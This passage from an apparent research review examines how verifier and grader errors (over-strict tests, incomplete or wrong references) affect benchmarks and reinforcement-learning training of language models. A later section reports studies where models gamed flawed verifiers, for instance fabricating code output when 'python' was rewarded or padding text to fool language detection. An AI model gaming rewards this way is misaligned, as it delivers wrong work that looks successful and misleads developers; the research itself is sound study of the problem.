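The results allow a rough estimate of the tests' false negative rate. The top 30 agents had 11,162 accepted patches. If these were all correct, and so were the 1,331 that passed after the tests were loosened, the original tests rejected about 11% of correct patches. If only half of the 1,331 were correct, the rate would be about 6%. Both figures leave out any correct patches that failed on unflagged tasks. Rule-based verifiers in mathematics have a similar rate, about one in ten, but the errors here are far more concentrated. Under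 the first assumption, the rate on the flagged tasks alone is about 55%.

### The opposite risk

Developers who loosen tests also have to consider wrong patches that already pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made the tests of SWE-bench Verified stricter. A language model wrote tests for parts of the code that the original tests did not cover. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that the tests accepted, and added tests to catch them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%).

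Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 new test suites and found that 53 were themselves too strict because they encoded details of the reference patch. The method had one step to remove such details and another to relax tests that rejected equivalent patches, but these suites got through. The researchers corrected them before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving those tasks out gives 15.2%, so the main finding does not depend on the corrections. They call 53 out of 500 a false negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of test suites that were too strict, and the share of correct patches rejected could be higher or lower.

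Their leading example shows how hard it is to tell whether a patch is wrong or a test is too broad. The task django-10973 asks for a new way to pass a password to the database program PostgreSQL. The reference patch converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail an added test that uses a non-text password. Yu and colleagues regard these patches as wrong because the underlying Python function accepts only text. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords, so someone else might call the added test too broad.

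The two kinds of error can shift a single agent's score substantially in opposite directions. An agent called TRAE, running on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, solved 78.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the original tests and 62.2% with the stricter tests. Its score would be 87.8% if every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct.

### Unfair tests in training data

An unfair test in a benchmark makes the published score wrong, while in training it determines which behaviour earns a reward. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 training tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the usual check with the reference patch. For each task, an AI agent wrote correct patches that differed from the reference and plausible but wrong patches, then ran the tests on them. The tests were over-restrictive in 17.6% of the tasks and too loose in 30.0%. The over-restrictive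 share ranged from 8% to 23% across the collections.

In one over-restrictive task, walinuxagent-951, a help command leaves out one of the program's options. The agent added the option to the printed help text and confirmed that the command now showed it, but the patch earned a reward of 0. The test calls `usage()` and looks for the option in its return value, but the function prints the text and returns nothing. To pass, a patch must make `usage()` return the text, as the reference patch does, but the task description doesn't mention this change.

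*Arctic-SWE* includes two training comparisons, but neither isolates the effect of tests that reject working code. The first compares 7,500 approved tasks with 7,500 others, most of them rejected. The model trained on the approved tasks did better, but the rejected tasks had various problems, including loose tests, over-restrictive tests and faulty reference patches. The second compares original and strengthened tests on the same 4,889 tasks. The strengthened tests produced a better model, but the original tests for these tasks had all been too loose.

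According to Zhang and colleagues, a June 2026 paper from the Qwen team, *The Verification Horizon*, also found benefits from filtering training tasks, but it rated the quality of whole tasks. The experiment that most closely examines the effect of removing overspecified tests is therefore Zhang and colleagues' own, published in November 2026.

They audited SWE-Gym, a training collection built the same way as SWE-bench. Two AI systems examined each requirement that the tests imposed on a fix. If either suspected that a requirement was unfair, each wrote an alternative patch and ran the tests on it. They counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected a patch that followed the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were flawed by this standard. In about half of these, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not request.

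Whether an alternative patch was reasonable was a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without knowing the verdicts, and agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code settled 33 of them. The true share may therefore be somewhat below 55%. It is still much higher than the 17.6% in *Arctic-SWE*, partly because Liu and colleagues counted some similar problems separately. Liu's team rewrote the issue in another 6.9% of tasks because it omitted something the tests checked, and rejected 5.0% because the tests checked the wrong things.

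Where possible, Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue without changing the tests. One task, moto-4846, asks for an error when someone removes a permission that does not exist, but its test also requires an exact error message. The model they were training, Qwen3.5-9B, failed all eight attempts at the original task and passed seven of eight after they added the message to the issue. This repair works well for a message that users see. Liu and colleagues avoid adding the requirement when a test depends on the internal design of the reference patch, because the task would then be to reproduce that design.

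For the training experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared 512 original tasks with 512 from the audited collection. They matched the two sets for difficulty and trained the model three times on each.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro V2 (638 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
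| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on the audited tasks gained more on average across the two benchmarks than any run on the original ones. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a rewritten issue, so the experiment mainly shows the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones. The replacements included difficult tasks that the model could learn to solve, and the researchers could not separate the benefit of adding those tasks from the benefit of removing unfair tests. The study also covers only one small model.

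The third row of results matters because developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. In the original set, 74% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct patches, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks therefore removes many flawed ones, but these had little influence on training, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved stayed in the data and supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from.

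### Computer-use tasks

Single-reference grading can be even more literal for agents that operate office software. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in which an agent must read emails, find a genuine approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result once with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 on this task while two weaker models scored 1, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that the leading model's checklist was correct. In another task, an agent that successfully schedules a meeting by a slightly different route gets 0, the same score as an agent that does nothing. Graders for office work can also be far too lenient. When Shi and colleagues changed the most important number in the reference documents for 38 tasks of their own, 25 of the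 automatic graders still gave full marks, and the other 13 reduced the score by at most 10.7%.

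## What goes wrong when open-ended answers are compared with one reference?

A language model asked for the largest city in Ohio correctly answered Columbus, but the data set's references still listed Cleveland, which used to be the largest. Exact string matching and a model grader that had only the references both scored the answer 0. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes this case and measures how often such errors occur in short answers to factual questions.

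### Correct answers missing from the references

Feng and colleagues compared exact matching with human judgement on 141 answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and others were rejected because the list of references was incomplete or partly wrong. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

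Model graders recognise more paraphrases, but when given only the references, they can still reject correct answers that the references omit. In a set of 624 answers, one such grader rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of these rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. An answer that matches a reference is therefore almost always right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong.

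Giving the grader independent facts helps with these cases. The researchers found 26 answers that their annotators judged correct but the data set's labels marked incorrect. On a scale from 0 to 1, graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while graders with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. The sample contains only answers that the references did not cover, so it indicates how much the facts can raise the scores of such answers but not how often a grader needs them.

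A larger sample of 998 answers from an existing data set, EVOUNA, gives a better idea of how often correct answers are rejected. The data set marked about half of them incorrect. Feng and colleagues estimate that 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, while 4% of those marked correct were wrong. If the same percentages held for a model with three quarters of its answers marked correct, about 9% of its factually correct answers would be marked incorrect, which is close to the rate for rule-based verifiers in mathematics. For a model with only half its answers marked correct, the figure would be about 24%.

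These errors can also affect whether a system answers at all. Some systems give an answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold, and developers use graded answers to decide whether to adjust the model's stated confidence. In the first experiment, exact matching marked so many correct answers wrong that it favoured adjustments that lowered confidence. With a threshold of 80%, the adjusted systems gave 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found an effect in the same direction, but it was much smaller and its 95% interval included zero.

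### Checking facts when the reference does not match

Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, that uses the references only to accept answers. It searches Wikipedia using the question alone, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds, and a language model summarises the results in a short note. If the answer matches a reference, it normally gets full marks. Otherwise the model judges the answer against the note, or from its own knowledge if the note is inconclusive.

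On the EVOUNA sample, correct answers lost an average of 8% of the available marks under FactForm and 20% under a yes-or-no grader that was given only the references. But FactForm also gave wrong answers an average of 7% of the marks, compared with 3% for the simpler grader. One question was which number on the Beaufort wind scale corresponds to a gale. The reference was 8, but FactForm also accepted 9 because its note loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9.

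FactForm was less accurate than the simpler grader on answers that the data set marked correct, and it cost about four times as much. Its advantage in average error also disappeared when the researchers replaced the grading model with GPT-6.1 Terra and compared the graders on the answers that all of them had scored. It is therefore most useful where the references are likely to be incomplete or out of date. The researchers tested it only as an evaluation tool, so its performance as a training reward is unknown.

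### When a grader overrides the reference

A model grader's training may lead it to accept Columbus as the largest city in Ohio even when the reference gives a different answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model graders on such conflicts. The researchers took questions from four data sets and replaced each reference with a wrong answer of the same type. For each question, they wrote one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement.

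In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the replacement reference is Bing Russell. GPT-4o rejected a response that matched this reference, on the grounds that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan. Lee and colleagues count this as an error because the grader's instructions were to compare the response with the reference, but the rejection is correct for a developer who wants to reward only true answers.

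The table shows the share of responses that four of the graders accepted on one data set, NQ-Open, when the wrong references were random.

| Grader | True answer, true reference | False answer, true reference | True answer, false reference | False answer that matches a false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 54.3% |
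| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.7% | 11.9% | 35.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 2.9% | 7.4% | 98.7% |

A perfect fact-checker would accept every true answer and reject every false one, whatever the reference. GPT-5 instead almost always accepts answers that match the reference and rejects those that don't, whether or not they are true. When the reference is false, GPT-4o rejects most answers, including both true ones and ones that match the reference. In training, it would therefore rarely reward the policy for repeating a wrong reference, but it would also rarely reward the true answer.

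The random replacements were often absurd, but mistakes in real data sets tend to look plausible. Lee and colleagues also tested plausible wrong references written by GPT-5. Given these references, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the false answers that matched them and only 3.4% of the true answers. A grader's knowledge therefore offers little protection against plausible wrong references, which are the ones a developer is most likely to miss.

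The researchers conclude that larger models do not solve the problem, but their results suggest that models trained to reason before answering largely follow the reference. When NQ-Open references were randomly replaced with false ones, Qwen-3-30B became 28.9 percentage points less accurate at judging whether responses matched the reference. Its reasoning version lost 7.2 points, and GPT-5 lost 2.8. Prompting was less effective. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss from 37.3 to 22.5 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3.

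### Is overriding the reference a good thing?

Whether a grader should override the reference with its own answer depends on which is wrong more often. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 references are wrong, that the grader would answer 200 of the questions wrongly, and that 20 questions fall into both groups. If the grader always followed its own answer, it would avoid the reference's mistake on 30 questions but replace a correct reference with a wrong answer on 180. In general, if a share e of references is wrong, a share g of the grader's answers is wrong, and both are wrong on a share b, overriding helps on e − b of the questions and harms on g − b. It does more good than harm only if e is greater than g.

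Real graders seem to be more selective than this. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the original reference with a grader's own answer on questions where the two disagreed. The graders were almost equally good at matching responses to either reference. So on questions they would probably have got wrong, they usually still followed the original reference. They also overrode references less often on fast-changing facts, where a model's knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

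### Using the policy's own probabilities as a reward

Some developers avoid graders by rewarding the policy for making the reference answer more probable. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, VeriFree. The policy first writes its reasoning and an answer. The training program then replaces the answer with the reference and uses as the reward the probability that the policy would have written the reference after that reasoning.

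VeriFree is closely related to exact matching. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the policy's answer and y* the reference. Under exact matching, the average reward for one piece of reasoning, over all the answers that the policy might write after it, is

E[reward | x, z] = Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

Here π(y | x, z) is the probability that the policy writes y, and 1[y = y*] is the exact-matching reward, which is 1 if the strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Every term except the reference's is therefore zero, so the sum equals the probability that VeriFree uses as its reward. Since the two rewards have the same average for every piece of reasoning, they give the same update on average. If the reference is the only correct string, both methods maximise the chance of a correct answer.

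VeriFree is also less noisy than exact matching. If the policy would write the reference 60% of the time after some reasoning, exact matching gives that reasoning a 1 or a 0 depending on which answer the program samples, while VeriFree always gives it 0.6.

But if more than one string is correct, VeriFree has the same weakness as exact matching. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the reference is "carbon dioxide". Here are invented probabilities for two pieces of reasoning.

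| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" | 60% | 5% |
| Probability of "CO2" | 30% | 90% |
| Probability of "oxygen" | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of a correct answer | 90% | 95% |
| VeriFree reward | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Reasoning B is slightly more likely to produce a correct answer but earns one-twelfth as much reward as reasoning A, because it usually leads to "CO2" instead of the reference wording. The update also directly raises the probability of the reference wording and lowers that of every other answer. If each answer were a single option, the update would lower the model's internal score for each of the others in proportion to its current probability. After reasoning A, it would therefore lower the score for "CO2" three times as much as the score for "oxygen".

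Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by training only on questions whose references had fewer than seven tokens, since short answers leave less room for paraphrase. They also added equivalent forms of the references to a mathematics training set, which improved results slightly. That test covered only variations that a mathematical checker could recognise, so it doesn't measure how much reward is lost on answers written in ordinary prose.

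On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, VeriFree raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 67.2%. A run with a trained model verifier reached 65.9%. But the reward in that run also included a penalty of up to 0.5 for answers whose length differed from the reference's, so, like VeriFree, it discouraged some valid paraphrases. Because the benchmark is multiple choice, it does not measure whether either model became worse at expressing an answer in different ways.

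### Averaging over tokens

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of reward less sensitive to wording by averaging the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. The product is the probability of the whole answer, and one unlikely word can make it very small. For example, if the three tokens of a reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

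Averaging the probabilities of the reference's words gives some credit to reasoning that leads to a paraphrase, but it can give the same credit to reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the reference is "carbon dioxide", and one piece of reasoning usually leads to "CO2" and another to "oxygen". If "carbon" has a probability of 0.05 after either one, and "dioxide" has a probability of 0.99 after "carbon", both score 0.52.

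RLPR corrects for easily guessed words by subtracting the score the reference gets without any reasoning, and it sets negative results to zero. If "carbon" had a probability of 0.3 without reasoning, the baseline would be about 0.65, and both pieces of reasoning would score zero. The correction therefore removes the credit that "CO2" deserves along with the undeserved credit for "oxygen".

Even so, the method compared well with conventional verifiers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and tested it on four general benchmarks and three mathematical ones.

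| Source of the reward | Average of general benchmarks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Rule-based verifier | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Trained model verifier (General Reasoner) | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |

RLPR's lead over the rule-based verifier was one point here, 0.7 points with a Gemma model and 3.8 points with a Llama model. Its lead over VeriFree is harder to interpret, because Yu and colleagues had to reproduce VeriFree on a model for which its developers had released no results. These comparisons suggest that developers can drop the separate verifier without much loss in performance, at least on questions like these. They don't show that a single reference is enough, since every method in the table relied on reference answers.

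### Why graders still benefit from references

Without a reference, model graders tend to be inconsistent and generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. By contrast, Su, Yu and colleagues found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that strong models agree closely with human graders when the models are given a correct reference.

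References can help even when a task has no single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 11 models to judge which of two responses better followed an instruction, on five data sets with human preferences. They showed each pair in both orders in case the order affected the judgment. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the graders, wrote most of the references.

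With references, the graders agreed with the human choice 79.1% of the time. Without them, they agreed 72.3% of the time using an existing prompt and 73.7% using the researchers' own prompt. The gain from references is therefore better measured as 5.4 percentage points, from the second comparison, because the researchers had also improved the prompt. Agreement also depended on how the graders were told to use the reference. Adding references to the existing prompt with little guidance raised agreement only to 74.0%. Telling graders to pick the response more similar to the reference gave 77.7%, slightly less than the 79.1% from asking them to use it as a guide to accuracy and quality.

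Weaker graders benefited most from references. For Llama-3-8B, agreement rose from 72.3% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt to 77.5% with references, but for Llama-3.1-70B it rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Some of the overall gain therefore probably comes from giving a weak grader access to a stronger model's answer. However, human-edited references also improved the judgements of frontier models on one difficult data set.

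The improvement carried over to training. Shi and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate references written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five responses to each of 60,000 instructions, compared them, and was trained to favour the best over the worst. Using references in these comparisons raised the Llama model's score from 67.5 to 73.1 on AlpacaEval and from 53.8 to 58.7 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general instruction following. The Qwen model's scores rose by 4.9 and 2.3 points on the same benchmarks. GPT models graded both benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect a style that those models score highly.

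A grader that uses a reference to compare two responses can choose the better one even when both differ from the reference, whereas a verifier that requires a match would give both of them 0. For the Qwen model, however, references helped less with creative tasks than with coding and mathematics.

A reference can even make a grader worse when many different responses are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that references helped graders with single-answer questions but not with news summaries. Graders looking for errors in a summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552 with a correct reference summary and 0.565 with no supporting material, where 0.5 is chance. When graders had the original article, a larger share of their complaints identified real errors, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. This is probably because graders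 mistake accurate details from the article for errors when the reference summary leaves them out.

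## What does a wrongly rejected answer do to learning?

A correct answer that the verifier rejects earns the same reward as a wrong one, so training usually makes both less likely. The size of the effect depends on the other rollouts in the group.

If four of the eight rollouts in a group are correct and the verifier judges all eight properly, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The table shows what happens when the verifier rejects some of the correct rollouts, perhaps because their final answer is 0.5 and the reference is 1/2.

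| Correct rollouts rejected | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout, right or wrong | Total for the four correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +4.00 |
| 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +3.10 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.31 |
| 3 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.51 |
| 4 | (none accepted) | 0 | 0 |

With three wrongful rejections, the one accepted rollout gets about +2.65, while the three rejected ones get about −0.38, the same as the four wrong answers. The update strongly favours whatever the accepted rollout did and mildly discourages three solutions that may be just as good. Over many groups, this can also make solutions less varied. The total in the last column is still positive, so the group still favours correct answers overall, but the total is only 38% of what it should be. If the verifier rejects all four correct answers, the group gives no signal.

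On easy questions, a wrongful rejection can create a training signal where there should be none. If all eight rollouts are correct and the verifier accepts them all, every advantage is zero. If it rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the policy can only learn to avoid whatever made the rejected answer different.

### Measurements from training runs

To see how often this happens, Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 5,000 hard problems from Big-Math. Prime Verifier supplied the rewards for eight rollouts per problem. The researchers then regraded the rollouts with the language models from their audit. On average, about 20% of all rollouts were correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected.

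This is well above the one in ten that other measurements suggest for mathematics, especially since the 20% is a share of all rollouts, including wrong ones. The rate is probably high partly because the researchers looked for hard problems by keeping those where the verifier had accepted few answers from other models. This selection favours problems whose correct answers the verifier fails to recognise, just as it concentrates wrong answer keys. Training runs may therefore have more wrongful rejections than an audit of ordinary problems would suggest.

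Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no rollouts for 50% of the prompts, but the regrading found that only 35% had no correct rollouts. So the policy had produced at least one correct answer for about three in ten of the prompts it seemed unable to solve. These are large losses, because a single correct answer in a group of eight should get an advantage of +2.65. The gap narrowed later in training.

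A verifier's errors often wipe out whole groups because rollouts for the same question tend to share a form that the verifier can't handle. If the errors were independent, a verifier that rejected each correct rollout 10% of the time would reject all four in a group only once in 10,000 groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on rollouts in the same group of eight, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean that the whole group fails together. They caution that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

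### When errors are random

The simplest theory of verifier errors assumes that they depend only on whether a response is correct. Let ρ⁻ be the false negative rate, ρ⁺ the false positive rate, and c the share of rollouts that are correct. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, a wrong one earns ρ⁺, and the average reward in the group is

q = c(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − c)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + Jc, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

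Subtracting this average gives the signal for each type of response:

- correct: (1 − ρ⁻) − q = J(1 − c)
- wrong: ρ⁺ − q = −Jc

With a perfect verifier, J (which statisticians call Youden's index) is 1, and the two signals are 1 − c and −c. Random errors multiply both signals by J. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.9. One that accepts 60% of answers whether or not they are correct has a J of 0, and its rewards give no information about which answers are correct.

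GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the average gap between correct and wrong responses is J/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to work out how training changes p, the policy's probability of giving a wrong response:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. As long as the policy gives both correct and wrong responses, every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues prove that in this model, p falls to 0 if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and rises to 1 if J is negative. When J is positive, errors therefore change the rate of learning but not the final value of p. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

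The proof requires a policy that sometimes answers correctly at the start. It also simplifies training by averaging over the randomness of sampling a few rollouts, assuming small updates, and leaving out GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and some wrong answers remain. A lower J then means a less accurate final model, however long training continues.

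To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. The table shows the model's accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs for each setting. Its accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
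| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory, with a collapse at a J of only −0.1. But each run stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on school word problems by giving small Qwen models with noisy rewards more rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computing power.

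The two runs with a J of 0.3 also differ, and the one with false negatives did better. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result that, late in training, wrong answers disappear faster if there are no false negatives, but that result would favor the run without them.

The standard deviation in their formula is a better explanation. For a question that the policy solves 13% of the time, the formula predicts that learning will start at 52% of normal speed if the verifier rejects 70% of correct programs, and at 23% if it accepts 70% of wrong ones. The actual gains in accuracy were 40% and 23% of the gain with perfect rewards.

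The formula implies that random false negatives do less harm than equally frequent false positives when the policy answers a question correctly less than half the time, and more harm when it is right more than half the time. A verifier that rejects correct answers may therefore be a minor problem on hard questions but a bigger one as the policy improves.

### Correcting the update

If a developer knows the error rates, they can in principle correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction needs both error rates. The standard form of such a correction replaces each reward r with

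(r − ρ⁺) / J

The average corrected reward is then exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. But when J is small, the division magnifies random variation in the rewards, so the updates become erratic.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ⁻. A training program can give accepted responses a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones ρ⁻ − 1. If the false negative rate is 10%, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A correct response then has a 90% chance of getting +0.1 and a 10% chance of getting −0.9, which average to zero. If there are no false positives, a wrong response always gets −0.9. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and false negatives no longer count against correct responses on average.

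Either correction has to come after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to 0 and 1.11, for example, increases the mean and the standard deviation by the same proportion, so the normalised advantages stay the same.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small model grader. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made a verifier reject certain formats. With a real rule-based verifier, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often rewards flip, then removes the resulting bias.

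These methods use average error rates, so they can't identify which rejections were mistaken. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers overall because it rejects every correct answer to one question in ten. On those questions, every rollout gets the same weight, so the correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Errors in reference answers cause the same problem. When Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction on such errors in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even with the true noise rate.

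### Errors that depend on the response

Real verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. If a verifier always rejects a certain format, the policy can learn to avoid that format, which it can't do with random rejections. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can grade these perfectly, so they could add one error at a time and still measure the model's true accuracy.

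They trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows how often each model's answers to new problems were correct.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
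| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers with the LaTeX marker, the models first stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect verifier. But a delay can still lower the final score if training ends on schedule. OLMo finished 8.9 points lower when the verifier required the marker, and 13.5 points lower when it rejected half of all correct answers at random. For OLMo, random false negatives lowered the score more than random false positives did, as the formula predicts for a policy that answers most questions correctly. For Qwen, the difference was small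 and in the opposite direction.

The most extreme verifier gave no reward to any answer in English. It rejected nearly every correct answer at first, yet both models still learned. Qwen began to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words to its responses, which caused the language-detection software to misclassify them as non-English. A policy can therefore learn despite a very high false negative rate if it sometimes produces a form of answer that the verifier accepts, though it may also learn an unwanted habit. If the verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, however, the policy learns nothing from training on that area.

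False positives were more harmful. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, the models learned to give approximate answers, and by about step 50 almost every rollout earned a reward. With identical rewards, every advantage was zero and learning stalled. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already produce near misses, did even worse. Its accuracy stalled when the verifier accepted errors of one part in ten thousand, the same tolerance as the cascade in Xin's audit, and collapsed at larger tolerances.

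The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of a mostly correct solution. Models rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like code and then made up its output, so training reinforced a bad method.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that responses containing a given phrase would have under a perfect verifier. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. If responses containing the phrase were common and worse than average at the start, accuracy usually collapsed. After training with "reason step by", for example, the model repeated its prompt instead of solving the problem. If responses containing the phrase were better than average, accuracy tended to stall. Rare phrases that came with poor answers usually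 faded harmlessly.

The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm false positives do. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, but the results were worse, particularly for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer who loosens a grader to fix false negatives could make training worse even if total errors fall.

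Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten turned most of the stalls into delays, but the researchers had to use it on every other step to prevent the "python" collapse.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question. Of eight rollouts, five are correct, two give the key's wrong answer, and one gives another wrong answer. The two that match the key get an advantage of +1.73, and the five correct ones get −0.58. The verifier accepts some wrong answers to this question and no correct ones, so J is negative for the question even if it is high for the data set as a whole. Such training may also teach a model to give the answer the grader will accept instead of the one its reasoning supports.

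A wrong key affects learning only if the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out. If no rollout matches the key, every reward is 0 and the question has no effect. The most harmful wrong keys are therefore probably those that match mistakes the model already tends to make.

Some researchers had concluded that wrong answer keys do little harm, but some of their evidence came from mislabelled data. In one well-known experiment, a model trained entirely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own supposedly wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems came within five points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang sampled 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Single-reference grading had rejected them either because the key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker failed to recognise an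 equivalent form.

To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They used a rule-based checker and GPT-5 to find supposedly wrong answers that matched one on the list, and removed 16.4% of the data. A manual check of 100 of the final judgements found no errors.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the remaining 12,769 problems. When every reference answer was wrong, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box.

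The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points on average when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Known error rates in mathematical answer keys mostly fall between about 1% and 15%, so the expected loss in practice is at the lower end of the range of losses. However, keys with ordinary human errors may have different effects.

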